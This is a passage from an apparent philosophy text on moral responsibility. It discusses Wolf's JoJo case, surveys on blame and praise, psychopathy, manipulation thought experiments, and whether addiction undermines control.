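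If Vargas is right, looking at a person at a single moment may reveal only a capacity for dealing with that kind of circumstance. But people move between circumstances and can use the good ones to prepare for the bad. Nadia can write her statement while she is calm, or ask a friend to sit beside her. This control belongs more clearly to the whole person than a mechanism's responsiveness does, because it draws on her memory, her plans and her knowledge of her own weaknesses. It doesn't protect her against influences she never notices, and it depends on having enough good circumstances to prepare in. A man who is seldom sober or rested, or who lives among people who want him to drink, may when calm respond to reasons as well as Nadia does, and still have much less control over his actions than she has over hers.

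## Does it matter whether a person's values are sound, or how they were acquired?

Nadia let Owen down against her better judgement. Other people do much worse things with no inner conflict, because they think what they are doing is right or even admirable. The standard example is JoJo, from Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, a sadistic dictator. He spends his childhood at his father's side, admires him, and comes to share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, to torture chambers or to their deaths on a whim. Nobody makes him do it, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers emphatically that he does.

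JoJo passes the main tests that deep-self theorists have proposed. He wants to be moved by the desires that move him, as Frankfurt requires, and he does what he judges worth doing, as Watson requires. Yet Wolf doubts that he is responsible for what he does, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. If she is right, people are not always responsible for actions that express their deep selves.

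### Sanity

We could try to repair the theory by requiring that people have created their own deep selves, but Wolf thinks nobody could meet this requirement. To choose our values we would need some values to choose by, and we wouldn't have chosen those. Neither JoJo nor a child of kind parents had any say in the values they started with, so Wolf looks for a difference in what they can do now. The child of kind parents can notice and correct her mistaken values, and JoJo can't.

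Wolf defines sanity as the ability to know right from wrong and to appreciate the world for what it is. She adapts the idea from the M'Naghten rule in criminal law, under which a defendant is sane if he knows what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong. On her view, people are responsible if their desires govern their actions, their deep selves govern their desires, and their deep selves are sane.

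The sanity condition concerns a person's present abilities, although the story is mostly about JoJo's childhood. If a head injury had left another man equally unable to see what is wrong with torture, Wolf would have to excuse him too. She would not have to excuse a dictator's child who could see what is wrong with it but never thought about it, like the sister in Zhang's story of the triplets.

Wolf gives a similar partial excuse to the slave owners of the 1850s, the Nazis of the 1930s and many male chauvinists of her father's generation, because their societies encouraged them to act as they did and they could not help having mistaken values. It is hard to know how many of them this is true of. Huck Finn grew up among slave owners and shared their beliefs, but still responded to Jim as a friend.

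Faraci and Shoemaker raise the same doubt about JoJo. He doesn't know that torture is wrong, but that doesn't show he is unable to know it. They think he is simply ignorant, though in an unusual way. Most people who hurt someone unknowingly already accept that ill will is wrong, and they hurry to explain or apologise when they learn how their behaviour looked, whereas JoJo fully intends his ill will and doesn't know that it is wrong. Just telling him what other people think might make little difference, but with enough effort he might still come to understand. They also object that Wolf treats moral facts as part of the fabric of the world, which sane people perceive much as they perceive physical objects. This objection seems less serious, because someone who thinks that morality is whatever reasonable people would agree to can still say that some people are unable to follow the reasoning.

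### Cruel but not accountable

A woman in one of JoJo's cells might give little weight to the argument that he is insane, because he despises her and has her tortured for his own pleasure. In Watson's terms, his cruelty is attributable to him even if he is insane, so she can think of him as cruel and not merely dangerous, as a flood is. It is a further question whether she can fairly hold him accountable for ignoring a demand he could not understand.

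Deep-self theorists can accept this and leave their account of attributability as it is. Attributionists such as Smith and Scanlon would go further and hold JoJo fully to blame. On their view, he wrongs the prisoner by judging that her pain doesn't count against his amusement, whether or not he could have judged better. But if blaming someone involves demanding something of him, as Strawson thought, it is odd to blame a man who could never respond to the demand. The prisoner would still have good reason to hate JoJo and to want him overthrown.

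### Praise without alternatives

In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf developed the sanity condition into what she called the Reason View, which holds that responsible people are those who can do the right thing for the right reasons. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, explains why praise and blame have different requirements on this view. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is able to do so, and therefore deserves praise even if she couldn't have done anything else. Someone who does wrong deserves blame only if she was able to do right, which means she could have done otherwise.

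Wolf defends the claim about praise with the example of a swimmer who saves a drowning child because that is plainly what she has most reason to do. It's hard to see how she would be freer, or deserve more credit, if she had been able to let the child drown. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid took the opposite view. When an ancient author wrote that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise, Reid objected that, taken literally, this praised Cato's constitution rather than Cato himself. But most people would be pleased to hear that a friend was incapable of betraying them, and wouldn't think less of the friend for it.

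Wolf gives the example of Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be grading papers. Rose can fairly be blamed because she has the skills and knowledge she needs to do the right thing, and nothing prevents her from using them. Wolf thinks Rose would still be blameworthy if the laws of physics fixed every movement of her body, but not if psychological laws fixed her choice. R. Jay Wallace points out that incompatibilists, who think determinism rules out responsibility, will ask why a locked door would prevent Rose from grading but physical impossibility would not. Russell adds that unknown facts about Rose's psychology may fully explain her choice, in which case we might never be able to tell whether she or anyone else was to blame.

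Fischer and Ravizza object that Wolf has misidentified what excuses people. They think an addict has an excuse because his powers of reasoning and self-control are impaired, not because he had no alternative. Jones₄ had no alternative either, but his powers of reasoning were fine. Wolf could answer, as Nelkin does, that Black never actually interferes. Nelkin defends an asymmetry much like Wolf's, and Watson has remarked that, as far as he knows, only she and Wolf accept it. On Nelkin's understanding of ability, their view is less strange than it sounds, because praise and blame require the same ability and people who act well have already shown that they have it.

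### Surveys about JoJo

Wolf assumed that most people would intuitively judge that JoJo isn't responsible. Faraci and Shoemaker tested this in 2010. They gave each of three stories to a different group of thirty students and asked how blameworthy the dictator was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

| Story | Average blame |
|---|---|
| A cruel dictator, with nothing said about his childhood | 5.80 |
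| JoJo, raised by his father in a country cut off from the outside world | 4.77 |
| JoJo, raised in the same way but sent abroad for a year at 21, where he learns that other leaders respect their subjects | 4.93 |

JoJo's upbringing reduced blame by about a point, but nobody thought he was entirely blameless. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected people to blame him more after his year abroad, since he could no longer claim ignorance of other values. The difference the year abroad made was far too small to be statistically significant, although with so few students they could easily have missed a modest effect. They suggested that people excuse JoJo to the extent that changing would be hard for him, and that a year abroad wouldn't make changing much easier.

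In *Huck vs. JoJo*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2014) also looked at praise, in a larger experiment. In their stories, a white man is a proud racist who thinks he has a duty to humiliate people who aren't white. He was raised either in New Orleans to respect everyone equally or on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous to be a racist. At 25 he moves to another town, where he sees a black man who has fallen over. He either spits on the man or goes against his own beliefs and helps him up. Between 83 and 85 people read each version.

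| What people rated | Raised to respect everyone | Raised to be a racist |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for spitting | 6.68 | 5.40 |
| Praise for helping | 4.28 | 5.40 |

The racist upbringing reduced blame but increased praise. Difficulty would explain both results, because people get less blame for failing at something hard and more praise for succeeding at it. This is close to Coates and Swenson's view that responsibility depends on how hard it was to act on a good reason. The difference in praise could also be due to the man from New Orleans, who became a racist despite what he had learned as a child. Readers may have been reluctant to praise him for anything. In a 2015 post for Oxford University Press, Shoemaker says that in the studies he and Faraci have run, this type of ignorance has always reduced blame a little and never reduced praise, but has increased praise only in some.

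These surveys are good evidence that Wolf was wrong about what most people think when they hear JoJo's story. They are weaker evidence against the sanity condition itself, because respondents may not have believed that JoJo was unable to know better. Faraci and Shoemaker's own students resisted Wolf's conclusion because they found it extremely hard to believe that anyone could fail to see that torture is wrong.

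### Psychopathy

Some people may lack the ability Wolf has in mind. Researchers usually identify psychopaths with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which scores people on traits such as callousness, shallow emotions, habitual lying and impulsiveness. People with high scores tend to feel little guilt and to be unmoved by other people's distress. They can usually say what the law forbids, but perhaps they understand "don't hurt people" only the way everyone understands "don't park here", as a rule somebody made and may enforce. If so, they can't recognise moral reasons as such. Wolf would have grounds to excuse them, and so would Fischer and Ravizza, on whose theory people are responsible only if they can recognise some moral reasons. The psychopaths' cruelty would still be attributable to them, as JoJo's is to him.

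The evidence is disputed on whether psychopaths can see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals about two kinds of wrongdoing. Some acts, like hitting another child, seem wrong even if nobody has forbidden them, while others, like talking in class, seem wrong only because there is a rule. Young children can tell these apart, but the psychopaths largely did not. They treated both kinds as wrong even without a rule, and Blair suggested that they may have been trying to show how much they had reformed. In a 2012 study of 109 prisoners, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told the prisoners in advance how many acts on a list belonged to each kind, so they could not look better by putting every act in the first group. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy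 scores were no worse at sorting the acts. But a prisoner might be able to predict which acts other people consider immoral without seeing another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. Neither experiment settles whether psychopaths can see this, and the answer may differ from one to another.

The choice of words can also influence how much people blame a psychopath. The philosopher Marga Reimer points out that we can describe the unusual features of psychopaths' brains either as malfunctions or as differences. People who hear about a malfunction tend to regard the crimes as symptoms and blame the criminal less, while those who hear about a mere difference may take the brain scan as proof that he is thoroughly bad and blame him more. In 2012, Lisa Aspinwall and colleagues asked 181 American state judges to sentence an imaginary psychopath for a violent assault. Judges who also read expert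 evidence about a biological cause of psychopathy gave him 12.83 years on average, compared with 13.93 years from the others.

Calling psychopathy a "malfunction" should not by itself change what psychopaths deserve. A five-year-old has no disorder but is not fully responsible. The legal scholar Stephen Morse describes a businessman with hypomania, a mild form of mania, who is unusually sharp and energetic during some stages of his illness and is perfectly competent to sign a contract. A brain abnormality excuses someone only if it impairs the abilities that responsibility requires, and we can ask whether it does without deciding whether to call it a disorder.

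### New values overnight

JoJo acquired his values slowly, roughly as most children do, but the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a woman, Sally, who acquires hers overnight. Sally is kind, and her values leave no room for any wish to kill. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases those values and implants those of a ruthless man called Chuck, leaving her memory intact. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* quotes the passage in which she wakes up wanting to stalk and kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, because she has never thought him worse than unpleasant. But when she reflects on it, she correctly judges that it fits her values, sees no good reason to resist it if she can get away with the murder, and starts to plan.

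If Sally kills George that day, her action will express what she now values, but most people would still see her as another victim of the psychologists. According to *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018), critics have used cases of manipulation against Frankfurt's theory because it considers only how a person's psychology is structured when they act.

Frankfurt stood by this feature of his theory. He imagined a manipulator, part devil and part neurologist. If the manipulator keeps adjusting someone's mind from moment to moment, that person is not acting freely. But if the manipulator gives someone a stable character and then stops interfering, Frankfurt saw no reason to deny that the person could act freely and be morally responsible. Everyone's character comes from causes they didn't control, and on his view it doesn't matter whether those causes were parents, accidents or neurologists.

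Fischer and Ravizza think it matters how people acquired their values, because to be morally responsible, people must have taken responsibility for the mechanisms they act from. Sally did this as a child for her ordinary way of making decisions, but she has never done it for decisions based on Chuck's values. Even if the psychologists had also implanted the belief that she is a fair target of blame for acting on those values, she wouldn't hold that belief on the basis of appropriate evidence, which Fischer and Ravizza require.

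The effect of time seems to support the view that a person's history matters. Suppose that Sally doesn't kill anyone until twenty years later, after learning what the psychologists did and deciding that she prefers to stay as she is. She now seems much less like their victim, although her values are the same as on the first morning. Frankfurt might say that a character needs time to become stable, but this would concede that the past matters at least a little. We can judge a person without knowing the complete history of their values, but it seems relevant whether they have had any chance to live with those values and reconsider them.

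Sally's excuse is therefore different from JoJo's. JoJo learned to see himself as an agent in much the usual way, so Fischer and Ravizza could accept that his mechanism is his own and excuse him only because it can't recognise moral reasons. Wolf's Reason View has the opposite difficulty. If the psychologists gave Chuck Sally's old, kind values, and he helped an elderly neighbour the next morning for the right reasons, the Reason View would imply that he deserved as much praise as anyone else, though it seems more natural to thank the psychologists.

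### Bill and Dr Z

Manipulation is also the basis of an argument against compatibilism. In a common version that De Marco and Cyr describe, people manipulate someone in a deterministic universe into doing something, perhaps by brain surgery. He doesn't seem responsible. If he doesn't differ in any relevant way from anyone else whose actions are determined, then nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible. Derk Pereboom's example is Professor Plum, who kills a woman after neuroscientists manipulate him. Plum endorses his desire to kill her, and his reasoning is moderately responsive to reasons, so he appears to meet the conditions that compatibilists usually set. Some compatibilists accept that he meets them and conclude that he is responsible. Others argue that manipulation on this scale would damage his ability to think and choose.

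The dispute depends partly on why manipulated people seem unfree, which Sripada (2011) investigated in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* through two experiments with a total of 360 people. Everyone read about Bill, who calmly decides to kill a woman he hates and wholeheartedly endorses it afterwards. A scientist called Dr Z also wanted her dead and planned to raise an orphan to kill her, having successfully raised five other children to kill other victims. In the main experiment, half of the 240 participants read that Dr Z had secretly raised Bill for this purpose. The other half read that another family had adopted Bill at the last minute and that he had come to hate the woman by chance.

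91 per cent agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will when Dr Z had not been involved, and 36 per cent agreed when he had. Sripada also asked people whether Bill had been misinformed or kept ignorant, and whether the killing conflicted with who he was deep down. These two beliefs accounted for 82 per cent of Dr Z's effect on judgements about Bill's freedom and responsibility, and the manipulation had no further significant effect once Sripada had allowed for them. People seemed to excuse Bill because they thought Dr Z had damaged him, rather than because the causes of his character were beyond his control. Most compatibilists would hope for this result. Another 120 people then read a version in which Dr Z had raised Bill but had taught him right from wrong and told him the truth about the woman, and 66 per cent of them said that Bill acted of his own free will.

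Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self*, objected to the wording of the questions. The statements meant to measure whether the killing conflicted with Bill's deep self included one that he "killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to" and another that described him as "constrained by Dr. Z". People might agree with these just because they thought Dr. Z was the ultimate cause of the killing, which is what incompatibilists say undermines freedom. Björnsson removed these phrases, replaced a question about control with one about whether Bill deserved punishment, and repeated the main experiment. Of the 361 participants, 301 passed a comprehension check. This time, 43 per cent of the effect of the manipulation remained after Björnsson allowed for beliefs about Bill's deep self and about what he knew.

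Björnsson also compared accounts of which judgements influenced which. The results fitted much better with the idea that people decide whether Bill is responsible and then describe his deep self accordingly than with Sripada's idea that they do the reverse. If this is right, it also casts doubt on a later experiment about the racist who spits or helps. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, asked 307 people whether what the man did expressed his true self, and concluded that their answers helped to explain how much they praised or blamed him. But the participants could have decided how much to praise or blame him first.

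Björnsson's objection to the wording is convincing, but the conclusion about the order of people's judgements is less secure because it rests on statistical comparisons of possible explanations. The remaining 43 per cent also does not show that most people are incompatibilists. Those who read about Dr Z's manipulation still gave Bill an average score of 5.1 out of 7 for freedom, responsibility and deserved punishment, compared with 6.6 from those who read the other version. Fischer and Ravizza, who are compatibilists, would also expect people to excuse Bill partly because of how he acquired his values. In *What Makes an Intuition a Compatibilist Intuition?* (2013), Gorin raised a different problem for Sripada. Many readers thought that Bill was misinformed or alienated from his action, which makes him a poor substitute for someone like Plum, who is supposed to meet all the usual compatibilist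 conditions.

### Combining the two theories

JoJo's cruelty expresses his deep self, but he may be unable to recognise any reason against it. Johnny could have remembered Camila's message, but his forgetting expressed nothing important about him. Each kind of theory has trouble with one of these cases, which is a reason to try combining them, as Michael McKenna and Chad Van Schoelandt propose in *Crossing a mesh theory with a reasons-responsive theory* (2016). Mesh theories, like Frankfurt's and Watson's, hold that a person is responsible when different parts of their psychology fit together in the right way.

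The theory of the self explains what an action shows about the person, including why JoJo's cruelty is his own in a way that Tom's feverish remark is not. It can also distinguish someone who struggles against an urge from someone who has no wish to stop, which Coates and Swenson's measure cannot always do. The reasons-responsiveness condition explains when it is fair to hold someone to a demand, and it can give grounds for excusing JoJo even though he is cruel.

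If people were responsible only for actions that were both responsive to reasons and expressions of their true selves, the dieter would not be responsible for her second slice of cake, since Frankfurt's and Watson's theories imply that it is not her own act. It seems better to use responsiveness to decide whether someone is accountable, and the theory of the self to decide what the action shows about them. The dieter and Johnny would then be accountable for lapses that reveal little about them, while JoJo's crimes would reveal a great deal about him even if he were not accountable for them. But neither condition would excuse Sally if the psychologists left her able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, since she would satisfy both on the morning she woke up with Chuck's values. To excuse her, we would have to add a requirement about the past, such as Fischer and Ravizza's condition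 that people take responsibility for their own mechanisms.

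## What if the fault lies in how someone lives?

Alan is a joiner in his forties who drinks half a bottle of whisky every evening, but he can hold off when he has a reason to. If he has to drive his daughter somewhere, he waits until afterwards to drink, and last winter he went a week without drinking because a customer was paying double for early starts. He enjoys whisky and likes the men he drinks with. But he has lost his marriage, most of his savings and some of the feeling in his feet, and at twenty-five he would have been appalled to be offered this life.

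Most of the theories discussed so far examine one action at a time, and they find little wrong with Alan's control over any particular glass. His case suggests an argument against them:

1. If an action comes from a person's own moderately reasons-responsive mechanism, the person has enough control over it to be responsible for it.
2. Many people with addictions respond to incentives, so the mechanisms behind their drug use are moderately responsive.
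3. Their drug use may also express what they value or who they take themselves to be, so deep-self theories need not find anything alien in it.
4. Yet something has gone wrong in how these people direct their lives, and it seems to be a failure of control.
5. So a person's control can fail even though each of their actions passes both tests.

A defender of the theories could reject the fourth premise and say that Alan has lived badly, as plenty of people do, but was in control of what he did. Someone who thinks that addiction takes away choice would reject the second premise.

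A life can go wrong even though each choice looks reasonable at the time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an evening with whisky is 5 points better for Alan than an evening without it, but makes each of the next hundred days 0.1 points worse through bad sleep, lost work and quarrels. He loses 10 points in all, twice what he gains. Once he has been drinking for a hundred days, every day is 10 points worse than it would have been, and drinking makes up for only 5 of them. But if he compares only the two ways of spending tonight, drinking is still 5 points better, just as it was on the first night. If he stopped, each of the next fifty days would be worse than if he had carried on.

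### Money or the drug

A good deal of evidence supports the second premise, and the philosopher Hanna Pickard (2017) reviews much of it in *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction*. In laboratory studies, people with addictions who are offered a choice between a dose of their drug and an immediate payment frequently take the money. In a treatment called contingency management, patients earn small sums or prizes when a urine test shows that they haven't used drugs. They are more likely to stay abstinent and keep to their treatment than patients who have only standard care, such as counselling. Some addicts put themselves through withdrawal to lower their tolerance, so that the drug will cost them less afterwards.

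Research on animals suggests the same. Most cocaine-addicted rats with nothing else to do will take more and more of the drug, sometimes until they die. But they will give up cocaine for saccharin or the chance to snuggle with another rat. Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, add that rats trained for a long time to take heroin, methamphetamine or alcohol also prefer a different reward when they can get one. They defend the view that addiction is a brain disease, but accept that most addicted people can choose well much of the time.

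This is more than enough for Fischer and Ravizza, who require only one reaction to a sufficient reason. But it doesn't show that addicts can respond equally well in every condition. Heilig and colleagues mention a 1940 study in which chimpanzees normally chose a banana over morphine but chose the morphine when in withdrawal. A person who takes the money in a laboratory may also know he can buy the drug on his way home.

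It also matters which reasons someone responds to. A patient who turns down cocaine for a small prize may have had much better reasons to turn it down for years, such as his job or his children. This shows that he can refuse, but it also suggests that he is moved more by how soon a benefit comes than by how good the reason is. Alan, too, stays sober for an early start tomorrow but not for the sake of his liver. Heilig and colleagues describe addiction as, among other things, a disorder of preferences that give too much weight to immediate rewards. So the experiments that support the second premise also give some support to the fourth.

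### A disorder of persons

The American philosopher Owen Flanagan was addicted to alcohol and sedatives on and off for about twenty years. In *The shame of addiction* (2013), he argues that addiction is a disorder of persons, not of their brains or genes.

Daniel Dennett distinguished persons from their parts and also described three levels at which we can explain behaviour, which Flanagan borrows. Suppose Ann is drinking coffee through a straw. At the person level, she wants the coffee. The systems that carry this out, such as the one that registers the cup, are one level down. The physical parts are below that, and they become important when something breaks. Ann, for example, is using a straw because she sprained both wrists. The higher levels depend on the lower ones but have properties of their own, just as a plastic ball is round although its molecules aren't. Similarly, only a person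 can be an addict, even though genes and brain circuits help to explain why someone becomes one.

This doesn't yet show that the disorder isn't in the brain. It is also a person, and not a pancreas, who is diabetic, and nobody infers that the pancreas must be healthy. Flanagan allows that addiction may involve disorders of the brain or genes. The argument depends more on what addiction consists of, which Flanagan thinks is two failures to meet standards that addicts themselves accept:

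- They fail to govern what they do by what they judge best. They decide not to use the drug, and then they use it.
- They fail to live up to their own hopes and ideals for a good life, because of the addiction.

Flanagan calls this the twin normative failure model, and finds support for it in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. Its eleven criteria for an alcohol disorder include drinking more than one intended, trying and failing to cut down, neglecting duties at work or home, and giving up important activities. None mentions the brain or genes. Even a rat that presses a lever until it dies can't break a promise to itself or see that its life is going badly.

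The first failure is more useful for understanding Alan. Suppose he resolves at breakfast not to drink that night, and his reasoning is excellent. In the evening he drinks, though he would have stayed sober if his daughter had needed a lift. If we test him at either time, we find a mechanism that responds to reasons. But he can't count on his morning conclusion to guide him at night. The dieter also broke a resolution when she took a second slice of cake, but she may keep most of her resolutions, whereas Alan has broken this one several hundred times.

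Flanagan goes further and says that addicts have reasons to stop and want to stop, but can't. This seems to conflict with the evidence about incentives, and with Flanagan's own remark that former addicts are abundant. Flanagan most plausibly means that they can't stop in the normal way, by deciding to and then doing it. They have to use whatever control they have left to arrange help, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast. According to a review by the psychiatrist Sally Satel (2025), *‘What Is It Like to Be an Addict?’ Review*, Flanagan makes clear in a recent book that addicts remain responsive to reasons for stopping despite changes in the brain, and holds them responsible for their relapses and for lying, cheating and stealing.

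The second failure isn't obviously a failure of control. People can fall short of their ideals because they were unlucky, or because their ideals were too high. Flanagan includes this failure because addicts are typically ashamed of who they have become as well as of what they do, and have to fix much more than their drug use. For example, someone who has stopped drinking may still have no friends who trust him.

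### Shame without blame

Flanagan thinks this shame is usually correct and often motivates people to recover. Critics might object that this brings back the old view of addiction as a moral failing. Flanagan replies that there can be shame without blame, since we say of an addict's life that "it is a shame". This argument is weak, because we also say it is a shame when rain spoils a wedding. Flanagan's better argument is that guilt is a kind of anger at oneself and normally involves blame, whereas people can be ashamed because they are disappointed in themselves, without being angry.

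Shame can also keep an addiction going. In a later essay, *The shame felt in addiction often isn't toxic*, Flanagan describes waking up every morning ashamed of having failed again, and driving to a petrol station to buy beers that would dull the feeling until the next day. He thinks shame should be about a habit and the harm it does, not about the whole person. Friends and professionals helped him see that he had been someone before the addiction, and that he could get rid of the habit without giving up on himself. Pickard is more worried about shame. In her clinical experience, patients who feel blamed tend to feel worthless and ashamed, and lose hope that they can change. Both rely largely on experience and testimony, and they may have different people in mind. A professor with a career and a family to return to can probably make better use of shame than someone who has never had either.

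Some addicts aren't ashamed at all. Pickard told Flanagan about people with schizoid personality disorder who really don't want friends and have a "relationship" with drugs instead, and about others who are too grandiose to think they could do wrong. Flanagan responded by restricting the model to exclude people with severe personality disorders, people in a manic phase, and people in places so bleak that nobody has a better life to aim for. This concession is sensible, but it means that shame is common in addiction and not part of what makes someone an addict.

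Akst (2025) reports in *How Freedom Lovers Can Reckon with Addicts and Addiction* that Flanagan's 2025 book distinguishes willing, unwilling and resigned addicts. Flanagan's example of a willing addict is the guitarist Keith Richards, who has said that he used heroin for many years. If a user like this is satisfied with his life and could stop if he saw reason to, the fourth premise is false of him, and the theories correctly imply that there is no failure. On the 2013 account, he isn't an addict either. But he may be wrong to think he could stop. He would then be a little like Fischer's driver whose steering would fail only if he tried to turn left, because each would discover the fault only by trying to go another way.

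Resigned addicts wanted to quit, couldn't, and gave up trying. Alan may become one. He would then break no resolutions because he would make none, but it would be absurd to say that his control had improved. So the first failure must depend on what would happen if someone made a resolution and tried to keep it, not just on how many they have broken.

### Being an addict as an identity

The third premise is that drug use may express what addicts value, and Pickard has done most to explain how. People take drugs for ordinary reasons, such as getting on better with others, coping with stress, relieving misery or having a good time. When someone's life is painful and offers few other comforts, the drug may be worth a great deal to them, even if it is ruining their health. Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, adds that some people use drugs to harm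 themselves, or even to die. Others are in denial about the damage or struggle with cravings. She thinks no single theory fits them all, and allows that brain pathology may matter too.

For some people, part of the explanation is that they think of themselves as addicts. In an extract from the book in Public Seminar, Pickard draws on a theory from social psychology that groups have norms about how their members should think and behave, and that members who value belonging try to conform. The norms for addicts are to use drugs, and to do so self-destructively. Someone whose friends, routines and sense of themselves all depend on the drug might not know who they were without it, and so may have a reason to keep using it that has little to do with craving.

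Pickard's evidence comes mainly from people who are trying to stop. The psychologist Robert West asked long-term smokers who had quit that week whether they were smokers or ex-smokers, and half said ex-smokers. Six months later, half of the self-described ex-smokers were still not smoking, compared with none of the others. Pickard suggests that calling oneself an ex-smoker greatly improves one's chances of becoming one. But those who did so may already have been more determined or less dependent, and so more likely to succeed whatever they called themselves. Later, larger studies have also linked such identities with abstinence, though Pickard describes this research as preliminary.

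Even if she is right, an addict's identity may not be his deep self. On Sripada's theory, people can be mistaken about what they care about, and Alan may think of himself as a drinker when he mostly cares about company. His drinking would still express that care, so the third premise is still true of him. But the example also suggests a kind of control that the usual tests ignore. If Alan joined a choir and came to think of himself as a singer who used to drink, he would change which reasons he finds persuasive on later evenings, which no single decision to refuse a glass does.

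### The case for a brain disease

In 1997, Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, declared that addiction is a brain disease. In the popular version of this view, repeated drug use changes the brain until the person can't help taking the drug. That would make the second premise false, and many addicts would have a complete excuse. The evidence about incentives makes this version very hard to defend. Heilig and colleagues instead argue that addiction changes the brain in ways that make bad choices more likely, even when better options are available. Addicts can still choose, but there is "a shift of prevailing choices that nevertheless can kill".

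They support this with several kinds of evidence. Studies that combine many brain scans have found that people addicted to alcohol have less grey matter in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in self-control, and in some other regions. Other scans show changes in the circuits that deal with reward and habit. These changes aren't specific to addiction, and scans of people who are already addicted can't show whether the changes or the addiction came first. Experiments on animals, however, have linked similar circuits to addictive behaviour more directly. Twin and adoption studies suggest that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in people's risk of alcohol addiction.

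Critics often point out that most people who meet the criteria for an addiction eventually recover, often without treatment. Pickard notes that most addicts stop by their early thirties, as they get jobs and have children. Heilig and colleagues reply that many people in these surveys may never have had a serious addiction. They cite an American study that tested whether people with a lifetime diagnosis of alcohol dependence would get the same diagnosis five years later. A lifetime diagnosis covers dependence at any time in a person's life, so everyone should have received it again.

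| Where researchers found the participants | Women who kept the diagnosis | Men who kept the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction treatment units | About 90% | 95% |
| The general community | About 30% | 65% |

Many of the apparent recoveries in community surveys could therefore reflect unreliable diagnoses. In a large national survey that critics rely on, nearly 10 per cent of people who had been dependent on alcohol did not recover during the study, which amounts to more than 1 per cent of the US population. Outcomes are worse for opioid users, who die at about 15 times the normal rate, and fewer than 30 per cent of the survivors are stably abstinent after ten to thirty years. This is a strong reply, because even if most people diagnosed with addiction recover, most of those whose control is most in doubt may not.

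In *Reevaluating the brain disease model of addiction*, Blithikioti, Fried and colleagues (2025) object that defenders of the model switch between two meanings of "brain disease". In the narrow sense, a brain disease must resemble Alzheimer's, in which brain damage causes the symptoms and doctors could identify the damage without relying on them. Decades of research haven't found a reliable sign of such damage for addiction. In the broad sense, every mental disorder is a brain disease because all mental activity depends on the brain. But the brain is also involved when a divorce makes someone depressed, and divorce isn't a brain disease. Blithikioti and colleagues add that genetic differences are correlated with divorce too. They also put the heritability of opioid use at only 38 per cent, whereas Heilig and colleagues say that heritability is higher for opioid addiction than for alcohol.

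The objection isn't quite fair to the revised model, which claims that a fault in the brain makes bad choices more likely. That claim isn't trivial, and it isn't about visible damage. But it is difficult to show that the brain is faulty and hasn't just learned a bad habit in the usual way. The most striking evidence that Blithikioti and colleagues discuss is a 2022 study which found that some smokers quit after strokes damaged parts of a particular brain network. This suggests that the network helps to keep people smoking, but not that anything was wrong with it before the stroke. Flanagan makes a similar point about treatment, noting that taking out a car's battery will stop the car but doesn't show that the battery was defective.

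### Does a brain pathology settle the matter?

Suppose defenders of the model are right, and a scan shows a pathology in Alan's prefrontal cortex. As with psychopathy, the pathology would excuse him only if it impaired the abilities that responsibility requires. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson applies this point to addiction in *Responsible Agency and Mental Disorder*. If Alan can't weigh his daughter's worries against his wish for a drink and act on the result, he has an excuse even if his scan is normal.

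Neuroscience is still relevant, since a pathology that made good choices less likely would be evidence that Alan finds them harder than other people do. But Jefferson's point also means that defenders of the usual theories can't dismiss the challenge by showing that addiction isn't a disease, because Alan's control over his life may be poor whatever we call his condition.

The label has some influence on what people think. Heather (2017), in *Q: Is Addiction a Brain Disease or a Moral Failing?*, cites a review of many studies which found that biological explanations of mental disorders reduced blame but made people more pessimistic about recovery and more inclined to think that patients were dangerous. In a survey of 200 people in Dundee that Heather had helped to conduct some thirty years earlier, 70 per cent agreed that alcoholism is best seen as a disease or illness, but this had little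 direct connection with their sympathy towards treating alcoholics. Their general attitude to people on the margins of society predicted that sympathy better. These findings matter a great deal for planning a public campaign, but we can't infer from them whether Alan deserves blame.

### A year instead of an evening

Fischer and Ravizza might try to meet the challenge by asking whether the way Alan manages his drinking over a year would respond to reasons for managing it differently, rather than whether his deliberation tonight would respond to a reason for staying sober. He does much worse on the year-long test. His doctor warned him in March and his wife left him in June. Each time he drank less for a week or two, but he was back to half a bottle by the end of the month.

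The theory needs a higher standard as well as a longer period. If it required only one reaction to a sufficient reason, Alan would still pass as long as a court could keep him sober for a year by testing him every morning and threatening him with prison. The higher standard might resemble Brink and Nelkin's, on which a person must regularly be able to act on sufficient reasons. Alan regularly acts on reasons that concern tonight but hardly ever on those that concern the year. With both changes, the theory can detect the failure that the fourth premise describes.

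It is hard to say how long the period should be. Consider a woman who used heroin throughout her twenties and stopped at thirty-one, when she had a baby. She looks unresponsive in any single year before she stopped, but over the whole decade she responded to a very good reason. We could choose the period that fits our purpose, as Vargas does with circumstances, but then people with different purposes may reach different verdicts about her. The same problem arose with Nadia's panic, where we had to choose a description of her mechanism instead of a length of time.

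If Alan's control over the year is poor, that may partly excuse him for still being a heavy drinker at the end of it, but it doesn't excuse him for driving home drunk on a particular night, when he could have left his keys with the barman. It is also hard to trace his present condition to an earlier choice for which he was fully responsible, because in the invented example no single evening did more harm than any other. The longer test seems most useful as an addition to the usual one, since it measures people's control over the pattern of their lives rather than over particular actions.

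### Responsibility without blame

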